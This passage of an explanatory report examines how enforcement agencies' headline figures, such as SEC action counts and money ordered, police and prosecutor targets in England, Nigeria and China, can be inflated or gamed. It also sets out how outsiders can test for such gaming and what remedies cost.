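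Velikonja's recount involves some judgement. She counts a case against a company and a separate case against its executives as two primary actions, which favours the SEC. She also excludes follow-on cases, which is less favourable. In fiscal 2014, 81 of the 246 follow-on actions had no earlier SEC case behind them, mostly because a criminal court had convicted the person first. Counting such cases as new raises the total to 588 for 2014 and 521 for 2009, so 2014 is again the busier year. Her best explanation for the increase is that managers told staff to search criminal records for people to bar, which is useful work but much easier than investigating a fraud.

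SEC leaders called fiscal 2014 a "very strong year for enforcement" and cited the number of actions when they asked Congress for a bigger budget. There is a reasonable case for counting follow-on actions, since each one takes staff time, and barring a dishonest broker may protect investors better than fining him. Velikonja agrees that the bars matter but wants them reported separately. The SEC started doing so about a month after she circulated a draft in September 2015, though it has continued to publish the combined total. Its enforcement staff had already told the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that such totals were open to manipulation.

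### Easy cases and the September rush

Cases against companies that miss their filing deadlines changed the SEC's total number of enforcement actions most. The SEC doesn't have to prove intent or even carelessness in these cases. Most of the companies are empty shells that never reply, so the SEC wins by default. It collects no fine and cancels the registration of their shares. The SEC used to bring about ten of these cases a year, but since 2010 it has brought more than 100 a year. Their share of all actions rose from 2% in fiscal 2003 to 20% in fiscal 2013.

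The SEC had a good reason to bring missed-filing cases. Fraudsters use the shares of dormant companies in "pump and dump" schemes, in which they talk up a share price and then sell. Between 2005 and 2014 the SEC cancelled the registrations of 4,075 companies, which Velikonja thinks deserves praise. But she objects that the combined total hid a fall in the number of cases in which the SEC had to prove intent or negligence. The total had grown by about 100 since 2004, while missed-filing cases had grown by more. An agency that has to show Congress a rising total has an incentive to bring quick cases that it is almost certain to win.

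The end of the fiscal year on 30 September has a similar effect. Velikonja cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the SEC filed several dozen follow-on cases in September 2013, possibly to increase that year's total. Filings still rise in September. Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026) counts 99 of fiscal 2026's 348 actions in that month, against an average of about 23 in each of the others. This doesn't prove that the SEC pads its figures, because lawyers in most offices finish work when a deadline approaches. Better evidence of padding would be an unusually large share of routine filings in September, or more lenient settlements than in March.

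### Money ordered and money collected

Velikonja found that the SEC's other headline figure, the total it orders offenders to pay, is less misleading than its count of actions but still too high. It includes disgorgement that a criminal court has already ordered the same person to repay, fines that go to another regulator, and penalties that the SEC waives because the offender has no money. Even a corrected total would show what offenders owe, not what they have paid. In fiscal 2014 the SEC obtained orders for $4,166 million and collected $2,109 million, or 51%.

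The gap was far wider in fiscal 2025, when the SEC reported a record $17.9 billion. According to *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, $14.9 billion of this came from one judgment against Robert Allen Stanford. He had run a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with the money of later ones. The SEC brought the case in 2009, and Stanford has been in custody since then. Little of the record total therefore reflects the SEC's work in 2025, and most of the money will probably never be collected.

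The SEC made its own adjustment in the results, which the CLS Blue Sky Blog reproduces, by removing the Stanford judgments and the disgorgement it "deemed satisfied" by another court's order.

| Fiscal 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total ordered | $17.9 billion |
| After removing the Stanford judgment | about $3.0 billion |
| After also removing sums covered by other courts' orders | about $2.7 billion |
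| Returned to investors during the year | $262 million |

The SEC noted that its annual statistics had never before separated out the sums covered by other courts. Separating them was one of the corrections Velikonja had proposed about ten years earlier. The $262 million in the last row of the table is not part of the amounts above it, because investors who received money in 2025 were mostly being repaid from earlier cases. Dividing it by $17.9 billion gives 1.5%, but that is not a recovery rate.

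The previous year's total, $8.2 billion for fiscal 2024, was also a record. Bracewell's *Fewer Cases, Sharper Focus* (2026), another law firm's analysis, attributes about 56% of it to one judgment against the cryptocurrency company Terraform Labs and its founder, Do Kwon. Terraform was already bankrupt, so both records came largely from defendants who could not pay.

### Fiscal 2026 and the parts that seem not to add up

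In November 2026 the SEC reported 348 actions for fiscal 2026. A Reuters review, published in The Straits Times' *US SEC enforcement activity plunges two years into Trump administration* (2026), found this was the fewest since 1991. The SEC obtained orders for $1.095 billion, or about $860 million without the $235 million covered by other courts' orders. The $860 million is about 68% below the adjusted figure for 2025, but the money returned to investors nearly tripled. Bracewell gives the figures for four years.

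| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone actions | 501 | 431 | 303 | 235 |
| Follow-on actions | 162 | 93 | 69 | 47 |
| Missed-filing actions | 121 | 59 | 84 | 66 |
| All actions | 784 | 583 | 456 | 348 |
| Ordered | $4.9bn | $8.2bn | $17.9bn | $1.1bn |
| Returned to investors | $930m | $345m | $262m | $731m |

Standalone actions are roughly what Velikonja would call primary actions, without the missed-filing cases. The first three rows add up to the fourth in every year, but other accounts of the 2026 results don't add up. Legal 500 reports 113 follow-on actions, 64% more than the previous year, and interprets the rise as a sign of the SEC's emphasis on holding individuals to account. It lists 66 missed-filing cases separately. With the 235 standalone actions, these would total 414, not 348.

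The subtotal of 113 already includes the missed-filing cases. National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026) uses the SEC's addendum to split it into 47 follow-on and 66 missed-filing actions, so follow-on actions fell by 32%. The SEC did not reclassify the missed-filing cases in its detailed data, and the 2025 figures from Meharban, Esmaili and Cohen (2026), three lawyers at Sidley Austin, use the same three groups. Combining the two kinds of case in one subtotal made a large fall look like a large rise. Readers comparing an agency's results over time should first check that the parts add up to the total in each year.

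### A better programme or a retreat

Paul Atkins, who became the SEC's chairman in 2025, says the number of actions and the amount of money are not the most informative measures of enforcement. Under him, the SEC accuses its previous leaders of pursuing headlines and high totals. Its main example is a campaign against financial firms that failed to archive their staff's business messages on messaging apps. From fiscal 2022 on, the campaign produced 95 actions and $2.3 billion in penalties, and the SEC now says it identified no direct harm to investors. The SEC also says fraud cases can take two years or more, so a shift towards fraud would at first reduce the number of actions.

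Critics see the fall in SEC cases as a retreat from enforcement. Senator Elizabeth Warren has promised that Congress will examine whether the SEC still protects the public. The enforcement division has lost 18% of its staff, according to Government Accountability Office data that Bracewell cites. From February 2025 the SEC dropped seven cases against cryptocurrency businesses, including Coinbase and Binance. The end of the messaging campaign explains only part of the fall. In fiscal 2024 the SEC brought recordkeeping charges against more than 70 firms. If each firm was a separate case, they account for a little over a third of the drop of 196 standalone actions between 2024 and 2026.

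The timing of the fall also points to the change of leadership. Mint's *SEC enforcement actions plummet during Trump administration, research finds* (2025) reports that researchers at New York University and the consultancy Cornerstone Research counted 56 actions against public companies and their subsidiaries in fiscal 2025. Of these, 52 began before the previous chairman, Gary Gensler, left in January, and only three came in the second half of the fiscal year. The previous low for a half-year, also after a change of administration, was 19. The SEC says that its former leaders rushed out cases before the inauguration, which would explain some of the contrast but not a total as low as three. Legal 500, also citing Cornerstone, reports that public companies and their subsidiaries faced less than 7% of the standalone actions in fiscal 2026, which is at most 16 cases.

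A government shutdown in October and November 2025 reduced the SEC's enforcement filings at the start of fiscal 2026, but filings were still low from April to June. Brattle, an economics consultancy, concludes in *Q3 Numbers Refine Picture of SEC Enforcement Trajectory* (2026) that the decline is structural, and that the SEC may also be becoming more selective.

The mix of cases is a more direct test of whether the SEC has moved staff from technical breaches to fraud. If it has, the number of fraud cases should hold steady or rise while the total falls. National Law Review's percentages imply about 63 cases over share offerings in fiscal 2026, many of them frauds on small investors, and about 31 over company accounts and audits, compared with 81 and 96 in Velikonja's figures for fiscal 2014. Offering cases fell by about a fifth while the total more than halved, which fits the SEC's account.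 But accounting cases fell by about two-thirds, which doesn't fit, because false company accounts are among the most harmful frauds the SEC deals with. The comparison is rough, since the categories may have changed in 12 years and a single year can be unusual.

Sweeps make the comparison harder still. Legal 500's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results For Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) reports that about 45 of the 235 standalone actions targeted entities that allegedly filed false registration forms to pass as American investment advisers. Such conduct is probably worth stopping, but a group of similar cases can raise the total, as the messaging cases did.

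The files that the SEC closed would provide better evidence. The agency disclosed for the first time that it had closed 1,095 matters without action in fiscal 2025, but it has not given a comparable figure for 2026. That number does not show how many were strong cases, so outside lawyers would need to review a random sample, as they could with cases that a prosecutor declines. The sample should include files closed before and after January 2025, with the dates hidden. A higher share of strong cases among the later files would support the critics. The SEC could also publish how many fraud investigations it opened each year. If it is right about the delay, investigations opened in 2025 and 2026 should lead to more fraud cases in fiscal 2027 and 2028.

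The SEC received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals in fiscal 2025, nearly 19% more than the year before. Tips, like cases, can increase without any increase in fraud, so they are of limited help in judging enforcement. The fall in enforcement activity is well documented, but the improvement in quality is so far mostly a forecast.

### Following the money from the offender to the victim

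The SEC under Atkins would prefer the public to look at money returned to investors, which is a better proxy for what victims gain than money ordered to be paid. But investors get money back only at the end of a long process, and agencies use the word "recovered" for several points in it. An invented case shows how far the figures can differ. A company director steals £10 million from a pension fund.

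| Stage | Amount | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Identified | £6 million | Property that investigators have traced to the director |
| Frozen | £5 million | Property that the director can no longer sell or move |
| Ordered confiscated | £8 million | What the judge decides the director must pay |
| Collected | £3 million | Money that has reached the authorities |
| Returned | £2.5 million | Money that has reached the pension fund |

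The amount can rise as well as fall from one stage to the next. In England and Wales a judge works out how much the offender gained and then how much the offender can pay. If the judge thinks the offender is hiding assets, the order can exceed what anybody has found. Here the director moved £1 million abroad before the court acted, and the judge believed at least another £2 million was hidden. By the time officials sold the frozen property, a mortgage lender had taken a share and prices had fallen. The property's court-appointed manager then took £500,000 in fees.

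An agency could therefore truthfully report this case as £8 million, £5 million or £2.5 million, depending on the stage it chose. The amount identified indicates how well investigators trace money. The amount frozen indicates how fast they act, since suspects who hear about an investigation often move assets within days. The amount ordered mainly reflects the scale of the crimes that reached court. Only the last two figures describe money that has changed hands.

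The total owed on confiscation orders is also hard to interpret. British courts add interest to unpaid orders, so the total can grow even without new ones. A large debt may mean that the authorities collect badly, or that judges have made big orders against people who have hidden or spent the money. Tracking orders by the year they were made, as the cohort conviction rate does with cases, gives a clearer figure. An agency might report that of £100 million ordered in 2021, it had collected £40 million by 2026, including £25 million returned to victims, and had written off £20 million as unrecoverable.

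Money that an agency reports as "returned" may include money that did not go to consumers. The US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, reported in 2014 that it had returned $66.9 million "to consumers and forwarded to the U.S. Treasury". Velikonja found in the small print that consumers received $38.58 million and the government received the rest. Fines usually go to the government too, so a large fine may please taxpayers but does not compensate the people who lost their savings.

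The National Audit Office, which audits UK government spending, estimated in *Confiscation orders* (2013) that the authorities in England and Wales collected about 26p for every £100 of criminal proceeds. The estimate of total proceeds is very uncertain because most of the crimes are hidden, but the error would have to be enormous to change the conclusion that confiscation takes back very little of what criminals make.

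### An agency that was meant to pay for itself

Recovered money and agency budgets are both counted in pounds, so they are easy to compare. The British government built the Assets Recovery Agency around that comparison. The agency began work in 2003 under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, and ministers expected the money it recovered to cover its costs within a few years. Its most important new power was to sue for property in the civil courts by showing that it was probably the proceeds of crime, without needing a conviction.

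The National Audit Office reported in *The Assets Recovery Agency* (2007) that by the end of 2006 the agency had spent £65 million and recovered £23 million, or about 35p for every pound spent. By the time the report came out, the government had already announced that it would merge the agency into the Serious Organised Crime Agency, a national police body. The merger took place in 2008, and prosecutors, including the Serious Fraud Office, gained the power to bring civil recovery cases themselves.

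The comparison was fair in that the government had chosen it in advance and people had approved the agency because of it, but it was a harsh test of whether civil recovery worked. The agency mostly took cases in which a criminal prosecution had failed or was not possible, so it started with the harder ones. Its opponents had good lawyers and strong reasons to test a new law in the higher courts. The agency paid its staff and lawyers from the first year but received money only when a case ended, which could be several years later. A comparison made in its fourth year therefore counted nearly all of the costs of its early cases but only part of the receipts.

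The £65 million did not include police or court costs. Police forces did much of the original investigation and referred cases to the agency, and the courts heard them. Even if the agency had covered its own costs, taxpayers might still have lost money overall.

### Why recoveries and costs are a poor comparison

The Serious Fraud Office (SFO) recovered just under £3 million in 2025-26 on a budget of £107 million, or about 3p for each pound. By that measure it would be one of the worst investments in government, though six years earlier it would have looked like one of the best. In January 2020 the aircraft maker Airbus agreed to pay €991 million in the UK to settle a bribery investigation, many times what the SFO spent that year. One very large case can also distort the SFO's counts of searches and charges.

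A high ratio of money brought in to money spent can make an agency look better than it is. The ratio may use money ordered rather than collected, as the SEC's headline figure does, or count a payment that another agency or court had already secured. It also favours cases that bring in a lot of money for little work, such as a company that reports its own bribery and settles, over cases that bring in almost nothing, such as an adviser who has already spent the savings of 300 pensioners. Finally, it counts a fine as a gain, though a fine mostly moves money from shareholders to the government and benefits society only if it deters lawbreaking or pays for something useful.

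The ratio of money recovered to money spent gives no credit for deterring crimes, keeping dishonest people out of an industry or sending an offender to prison. It also counts against an agency that acts early. Suppose an agency can shut down a Ponzi scheme in its first or sixth year. In the first year, investors have put in £1 million and half of it is still in the bank, so the agency recovers £500,000 and investors lose £500,000. By the sixth year, they have put in £50 million and a fifth is left, so the agency recovers £10 million and investors lose £40 million. If both investigations cost the same, the ratio is 20 times higher for the later one.

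Some people use the ratio to argue for larger budgets. Velikonja mentions research that found at least $6.20 in fines for each dollar the SEC spent, and says that by this measure there is far too little enforcement. Her test is right in principle, since an agency should grow until the next dollar it spends brings only a dollar of benefit. But $6.20 is an average over all the cases the SEC brought, and it probably brings the most rewarding ones first. The next case might yield $2 in fines for each dollar spent, or 50 cents. It might yield no fines and still be worth far more than it cost, if it persuades other firms to obey the law.

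## What happens when budgets and careers depend on the numbers

The SEC's count of easy cases could have grown without anyone there being dishonest. People with several duties tend to spend more time on the ones that bring a bigger budget or a promotion, which leaves less time for the others.

### Why the best bonus can be zero

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents an economic model of an employer who hires someone to do several tasks but can measure only some of them. One example is a teacher whose pupils are tested in basic skills, while nobody can test how well the teacher encourages curiosity. An investigator is in much the same position if headquarters can count the small fraud cases she handles but cannot judge her progress on one long investigation.

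In the model the employer pays a salary plus a bonus for the measured task. If the measurement is accurate, and the employer wants some work on both tasks, the best bonus is

bonus = *B*₁ − *B*₂ × (*C*₁₂ ÷ *C*₂₂)

*B*₁ is the value to the employer of one more hour on the counted cases, and *B*₂ is the value of one more hour on the long investigation. The *C* terms describe how the burden of effort on the investigator, such as tiredness, rises as she works more. The ratio of the *C* terms is the number of hours she takes from the long investigation for each extra hour on counted cases.

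For example, suppose an extra hour on small frauds is worth £100 to the public and an extra hour on the long investigation is worth £150. (These numbers are invented.) If the extra hour comes entirely from the investigator's spare time, the best bonus is the full £100. If half of it comes out of the long investigation, the best bonus is £25, and if two-thirds of it does, the best bonus is zero. If the whole hour does, the formula gives minus £50, which is a fine for closing small cases. An agency would normally stop at zero, because an investigator can avoid the fine by leaving small cases open.

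The full formula also divides this result by a number that grows with the investigator's dislike of risk and with the amount of luck in the count. Because juries are unpredictable, a bonus for convictions should be smaller than a bonus for completed files. The ratio can also be negative, which happens when work on one task makes the other easier. If small cases produce informants who help with large ones, for example, the best bonus is higher than it would be for the small cases alone.

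Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a stronger result for jobs in which the unmeasured task is essential. In their example, a homeowner can check when a building contractor finishes, but nobody can measure the contractor's care and helpfulness. If an hour spent on speed is as tiring as an hour spent on care, any bonus for finishing on time leads the contractor to stop taking care altogether. A fixed fee is then best, even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk.

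The proof assumes that people will do a reasonable amount of work for a fixed salary and divide their time as the employer asks. That is plausible for many investigators, who often care about their cases. But in an office where staff do very little without pressure, the work that a fixed salary is meant to protect is not being done, so a crude target might be an improvement. Much of the disagreement over targets in public services arises because people have different kinds of office in mind.

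### Twenty small frauds or one large one

Case counts can lead to bad choices even when nobody earns a bonus for them. A hypothetical team has enough hours in a year to prosecute either 20 small frauds with losses of £20,000 each or one pension fraud with losses of £10 million. The small cases involve £400,000 in total, a twenty-fifth of the loss in the pension case. But a manager whose budget depends on the number of cases has a reason to choose them, because they add 20 to the count instead of one.

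The risk of losing the pension case does not change the comparison much. With only a 10% chance of conviction, its expected value would still be £1 million, and the chance would have to fall below 4% before winning all 20 small fraud cases was worth more. Time is a bigger obstacle for the manager, because a four-year case adds nothing to the count in its first three years.

Counting money instead of cases would reverse the choice, but the office would then have little reason ever to prosecute a £20,000 fraud, even though that may be everything the victim had. People who steal modest amounts could learn that nobody will pursue them.

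### How agencies raise a figure without doing better

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) covers hospitals and ambulance services in England in the early 2000s, when the government published star ratings and managers could lose their jobs over poor results. It uses three categories of gaming that historians had documented in Soviet factories. Output distortion means meeting a target at the expense of work that nobody measures. A threshold effect occurs when results crowd around the required level because there is no reward for doing better. A ratchet effect occurs when managers hold back because next year's target will be based on this year's result.

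In enforcement, output distortion includes choosing easy cases. *The use of targets in policing* (Curtis, 2015), a senior police officer's review for the Home Secretary, lists instances in which forces pursued minor crimes instead of complex or more harmful ones to improve their figures. Dropping hard cases likewise raises a conviction rate, as with the invented office that tried only its strong cases. Bevan and Hood cite similar behaviour in medicine, where anecdotal reports described surgeons becoming reluctant to operate on high-risk patients once hospitals published death rates. Only about 2% of patients died, so a single extra death could greatly change a surgeon's figures for the year.

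An agency can also raise its total by splitting a case. If five people run one invoice fraud, a prosecutor can charge them together or file five cases. Five cases will look better in the annual report, but witnesses will have to give the same evidence five times. The SEC's three actions against Robert Gist also raised its total, though they had legitimate purposes.

Pressure to plead guilty is more serious because it can produce false convictions. Curtis reports that police chasing targets encouraged offenders to admit to crimes they had not committed. English courts can take additional offences into consideration at sentencing, so a burglar already going to prison may lose little by admitting to ten more burglaries, and the police clear ten cases. Prosecutors who offer very large discounts for guilty pleas similarly encourage defendants who are afraid of a trial to admit to crimes they did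 not commit.

Deadlines cause cases to bunch at the end of the year. Doctors told the British Medical Association that hospitals had brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring emergency department waiting times. An enforcement agency can do something similar by charging suspects in the last month of its financial year, before the evidence is ready, or by accepting a low settlement to add a case to the total.

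An agency may also hold back results if it expects this year's total to become next year's minimum. Bevan and Hood quote a Soviet saying that a wise director "fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". In a hypothetical fraud office with a target of 50 charges, the fiftieth comes in January and six more cases are ready. If the director expects the finance ministry to make 56 charges next year's minimum, the six cases will be held until April, when the new count starts, and the victims will have to wait.

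The obvious fixes for threshold and ratchet effects conflict. A ministry that sets the same target for every office gives the best offices no reason to improve, but basing each office's target on its past results punishes the offices that did well.

Bevan and Hood distinguish managers who volunteer their own failures, managers who try honestly, managers who share the government's aims but manipulate the figures if they have the chance, and a few who want to conceal what they are doing. They cannot say how common each kind is, but they worry that honest managers will learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage. In 2002, auditors spot-checked 41 hospital trusts and found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. An inaccurate figure is therefore much weaker evidence of dishonesty than it first appears.

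### Police targets in England and Wales

In the early 2000s, the British government set a target for "offences brought to justice", meaning crimes for which police and courts had dealt with an offender. According to the think tank Civitas, the baseline was 1.104 million offences in 1999-2000, and the total fell to 1.025 million by March 2002. In 2003 the Home Office's most senior official said that a total of 1.046 million was slightly ahead of the path to a target of 1.2 million, although it was still below the baseline. The government later lowered the target for 2005-06 to 1.15 million and set a higher one for 2007-08.

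HM Treasury's *2004 Spending Review PSAs* (2004), the agreements that attached targets to departments' budgets, gives that later target as 1.25 million crimes. It also required crime to fall by 15%. If offences brought to justice had risen from 1.025 million to 1.25 million while crime fell by 15%, the share of crimes that led to a sanction would have risen by more than 40%.

The easiest way to achieve such a rise was to deal with more minor offences. Gibbs (2020), in *The game of chasing police targets*, explains that the target treated all offences alike, whether they led to a prosecution or a penalty out of court. A caution for shoplifting therefore counted as much as a conviction for rape, which might take a detective a year. Teenagers were easy to catch, because many commit minor crimes and few hide the evidence. In 2007 the Youth Justice Board, which oversaw the youth justice system,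 acknowledged "some tension" between this target and its own aim of bringing fewer children into the system.

The number of children in England and Wales who received a first caution or conviction peaked at about 110,000 in 2006-07. In 2008 the government replaced the general target with one that concentrated on serious offences, and by 2012-13 the number was below 30,000. The timing supports Gibbs, who runs a charity that campaigns for a fairer justice system. But police forces also began diverting children from formal punishment during those years, so the change of target probably explains only part of the fall.

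Bonuses may have added to the pressure. Christian Today's *Targets mean police focus on minor crime* describes a report in which the journalist Harriet Sergeant said that senior officers could earn £5,000 to £15,000 for meeting government targets. One officer told her that the police were bringing more people to justice but "they are the wrong people". Christian Today's *Target-driven police 'letting crooks off lightly'* describes a related complaint from magistrates. John Howson, deputy chairman of their association, thought that police were charging some assaults as less serious offences than they were. A lesser charge usually takes less work, and it counted the same as a more serious one towards the 2004 target.

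The targets also affected the records used to judge the police. *Crime-recording* (2014), from the police inspectorate HMIC, describes an audit of 6,880 reports of crime across all 43 forces in England and Wales. The inspectors found that forces had failed to record 19% of reported crimes, or more than 800,000 a year. The unrecorded share was 33% for violence and 26% for sexual offences. The inspectors also checked 3,246 decisions to cancel a crime record and found that 664 were wrong, including more than 200 in rape cases.

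Leaving a crime unrecorded makes an area look safer and removes a case that the police might fail to solve, so a force under pressure has two reasons to do it. Yet the inspectors found little hard evidence of dishonest manipulation, even after they approached people who had said it was happening. They mainly blamed weak supervision and officers' poor knowledge of the rules. Officers had put 96% of the recorded crimes in the correct category, which suggests that downgrading, such as recording a burglary as a theft, was not widespread.

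Several forces admitted that pursuing targets had distorted their recording in the past, and Public Sector Executive reported that 39% of the staff who decided whether to record a crime mentioned performance and other pressures in the inspectorate's survey. The Home Secretary had abolished the last national police targets in 2010, four years before the audit, though some forces kept their own. The audit is strong evidence that the figures were wrong, but it cannot show how much of the error came from targets.

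Removing the targets did not immediately change how managers behaved. Curtis found that some forces still judged officers by how many people they arrested or searched. When ministers wanted more officers in "frontline" roles, forces met this demand partly by reclassifying jobs as frontline.

### Conviction totals in Nigeria

Nigeria's Economic and Financial Crimes Commission prosecutes fraud, money laundering and corruption. It announced 976 convictions in 2020, 3,785 in 2022 and 4,111 in 2024. It said it lost only 41 cases in 2022, a conviction rate of 98.9%. The agency is unlikely to have quadrupled its investigators and lawyers by 2022, so the average conviction probably took much less work that year than in 2020.

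The commission's regular announcements suggest why, since many concern young men who pleaded guilty to internet fraud, such as pretending to be a foreign lover to extract money. Cases against powerful defendants take much longer. The commission charged two former state governors, Joshua Dariye and Jolly Nyame, in 2007 and won convictions in 2018. The president pardoned both in 2022. A third, Orji Uzor Kalu, also faced charges in 2007. A court convicted him in December 2019, but the Supreme Court annulled the verdict five months later because the judge had already been promoted to a higher court when he gave it.

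A governor's conviction added one to the total, as did a teenager's for internet fraud. The smaller cases still matter, because internet fraud has many victims, and the delays in the governors' trials were largely caused by defence lawyers and the courts. Internet fraud may also have grown quickly. But a rise in convictions from 976 to 3,785 is no evidence that Nigeria became better at punishing corrupt officials, which is what many people have in mind when they praise or criticise the commission. To judge that, they would need the totals broken down by offence, by the size of the loss and by whether the defendant pleaded guilty.

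### Ratios for Chinese prosecutors

Chinese prosecutors decide whether the police may formally arrest a suspect and whether a case goes to trial. From 2020, the Supreme People's Procuratorate, which directs them, assessed local offices partly by ratios. The best known was the number of procedural steps per case, which rose each time a prosecutor, for example, sent a file back to the police for more evidence or extended a deadline. The aim was to spare people repeated delays. The national average fell from 1.87 steps per case in 2019 to 1.15 in 2021.

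Some of this fall probably benefited suspects and victims. But prosecutors should sometimes send back a doubtful file, and the ratio gave them a reason not to. The average does not show whether they had stopped causing needless delays or had stopped asking for evidence they needed.

*“四大检察”工作白皮书解析* (2024), a commentary in a Chinese prosecutors' journal, reports that prosecutors refused to approve 22.4% of arrests in 2019 and 43.4% in 2022. The share of suspects they decided not to prosecute rose from 9.5% to 26.3%, and the share held in custody before trial fell from 42.1% in 2020 to 26.6% in 2022. In 2023 both the refusal and the non-prosecution rates fell slightly. The commentary interprets the rise as growing restraint and the later dip as a calmer application of the same policy. National policy did favour fewer arrests in these years, but a larger share of trivial cases would also have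 raised both rates, even if prosecutors treated each type of case as before.

In January 2024 China's Supreme People's Procuratorate cut its list of case-quality indicators from 46 to 38, and the number of items on which it issued notices from 14 to six. Its *SPP streamlines case quality evaluation indicators for procuratorial organs* (2024) says the aim was to keep prosecutors from being "trapped by data". In October 2024 the Procuratorate announced that it would stop applying the indicator system, setting threshold values and ranking regions by their figures. Its *Annual Report on the Rule of Law in China released* (2025) lists the abolition of "unnecessary, inappropriate" assessments among the reforms of 2024.

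Prosecutors now face closer review of individual cases instead. Procuratorial Daily's *向科学管理要检察“生产力”* (2025) describes a system that relies on inspecting case quality and holding prosecutors responsible for their mistakes. Reviewers can judge details that a ratio leaves out, such as whether a request for more evidence was sensible. But reviews are slower and more subjective, and prosecutors who fear personal blame may avoid difficult decisions. The Procuratorate still collects statistics to follow trends, and researchers could use them to test the effect of the old ratios. If refusals of arrest and requests for more evidence changed sharply after October 2024 in the same types of case, the ratios had probably been influencing prosecutors' decisions.

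### The case for targets

Some of the best evidence that targets can work comes from England's health service, which was also the source of Bevan and Hood's best examples of gaming. By March 2003 almost no patients in England were waiting more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had similar health services but no star ratings, the shares waiting that long were 10%, 16% and 22%. The share of patients in England who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004, even though patient numbers rose.

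In 2004-05 hospitals reported that their emergency departments had dealt with 96% of patients within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a survey said they had been dealt with in that time. The survey figure had risen from 69% two years earlier, which suggests that much of the improvement was real even though hospitals overstated how good the service was.

The gains also came with harm elsewhere. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. According to its clinical records, 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

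Curtis is more sceptical. She found little evidence that targets improve performance in the public sector. Her view carries weight because her team visited 13 forces, but she had campaigned against targets before the Home Secretary, who also opposed them, asked her to write the review. The 6,000 police officers and staff who answered her survey had also chosen to take part. Comparisons as clean as the one between England and Scotland are rare in enforcement because ministers usually apply a target to every force at once, so the lack of evidence that police targets work is only weak evidence that they fail.

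Some police forces missed having targets after they abandoned them. Supporters told Curtis that targets showed staff what mattered and gave managers a way to celebrate success. One force reported that "the tangible goals" had disappeared overnight, leaving many people confused about what was expected of them.

Figures can also show that an agency is doing nothing. India's Enforcement Directorate won no convictions between 2005 and 2014, and several countries that joined the OECD's treaty against foreign bribery have still never convicted anybody under it. A zero may have an innocent cause, such as slow courts, but the agency's leaders at least have to say what it is. Requiring an explanation is easier to justify than setting a target, because it gives no extra reward for reaching a particular number of cases. Similarly, the inspectors found that police forces such as Kent and Merseyside quickly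 improved their crime recording once their leaders understood how bad it was.

### How an outsider can test for gaming

The simplest test is whether the mix of cases has changed, which a journalist or a parliamentary committee can often check from published figures. A hypothetical agency brings 40 large cases and 60 small ones in its first year, then 20 large and 120 small ones three years later. Its total has risen by 40%, but if a large case takes 2,000 hours and a small one 200, the work needed for its cases has fallen by about 30%, from 92,000 hours to 64,000. The hours per case should come from records the agency made before anyone used them to judge it, because staff could otherwise exaggerate the time that small cases take. An agency may also have good reasons to change its mix, such as a wave of small online frauds.

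Checking monthly totals takes little more effort. An agency that brings 120 cases a year, spread evenly, would expect about ten a month, and chance alone would almost never produce a month with 25. If April and May, the months after the deadline, are unusually quiet, the agency probably brought cases forward, which does little harm unless it rushed them.

Targets with a cut-off need a different graph. Investigators plotted emergency calls in England by the number of minutes ambulance crews took to reach them. The numbers should have fallen gradually as response times lengthened, but in a third of services staff had "corrected" some times to below the eight-minute target, which typically produced a spike just before eight minutes. The same test can be applied to an agency that must decide within 12 months whether to charge. A cluster of files closed at 11 months, followed by new files on the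 same suspects, would suggest manipulation.

A recount of a random sample is stronger evidence, but it needs access to the agency's files. The auditor applies a written definition to each case and compares the result with the agency's own count, as Velikonja did with the SEC's public list. Sample size limits what the auditor can conclude. The inspectors' 6,880 crime reports gave a precise national figure but averaged only 160 per force. If the true error rate is 19%, a random sample of 160 has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, so the inspectors could not reliably rank the forces. They judged that taking large enough samples from every force would be impractical and unaffordable.

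The auditor should also record whether each error made the agency look better or worse. Careless errors will sometimes make it look worse, so if nearly all the errors make it look better, carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

Independent data can show problems that are hidden in the agency's files. The survey of emergency patients was useful because hospitals had no control over it. For police, the equivalent is a survey that asks people whether they have been victims of crime, and for a fraud office it might be court records or complaints to banks. Such sources rarely measure exactly the same thing as the agency, so a steady gap between them is less worrying than one that grows after a target begins.

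### Remedies and what they cost

A government can keep publishing performance figures without setting numerical targets. The Home Office's *National Crime and Policing Measures* (2021) did this for murder, serious violence, neighbourhood crime and other priorities. The measures showed whether each figure should rise or fall, and many used data that police forces had not collected themselves. Without a target, nobody knows how much improvement is enough, and staff can still feel pressure to move the figure the right way. The Home Office's more recent *Police Performance Framework* includes some measures specifically to reduce perverse incentives. But City St George's *Reforms to British policing*, a university commentary, warns that a goal such as more charges for violence against women and girls could lead officers to make unnecessary arrests for minor offences.

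Another option is a narrower target, for solving particular crimes. Police Professional's *Police targets redux* argues that this would avoid the worst effects of the general target in 2004, and that police can control how many crimes they solve more directly than how many are committed. Officers would still have less reason to work on other crimes, so ministers would have to accept publicly that some offences matter less.

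Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest dividing jobs so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does those that are hard to measure. A fraud office could have one team for small cases, with a target, and another for complex cases, with steady salaries and review by experienced lawyers. Managers would then have to decide which team gets each case, and they could move awkward ones to the team without a target. Staff on the complex team might also become complacent, which would be hard to prove without a simple measure of their work.

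Bevan and Hood recommend that the government make its performance checks less predictable. Drivers may know where a speed camera is without knowing whether it is switched on. An inspectorate could likewise publish its methods in advance but choose the month and the files at random. Agencies may complain that this is unfair. Staff also cannot aim at a measure they learn about only afterwards, so they have less incentive to improve as well as less temptation to cheat.

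They also want inspectors to visit, because staff may tell a visitor about a problem that never appears in the data. Visits take experienced people away from other work and depend heavily on their judgement.

Several smaller changes to the counting rules would help an agency that keeps its targets.

| Change | Gaming it discourages | Cost |
|---|---|---|
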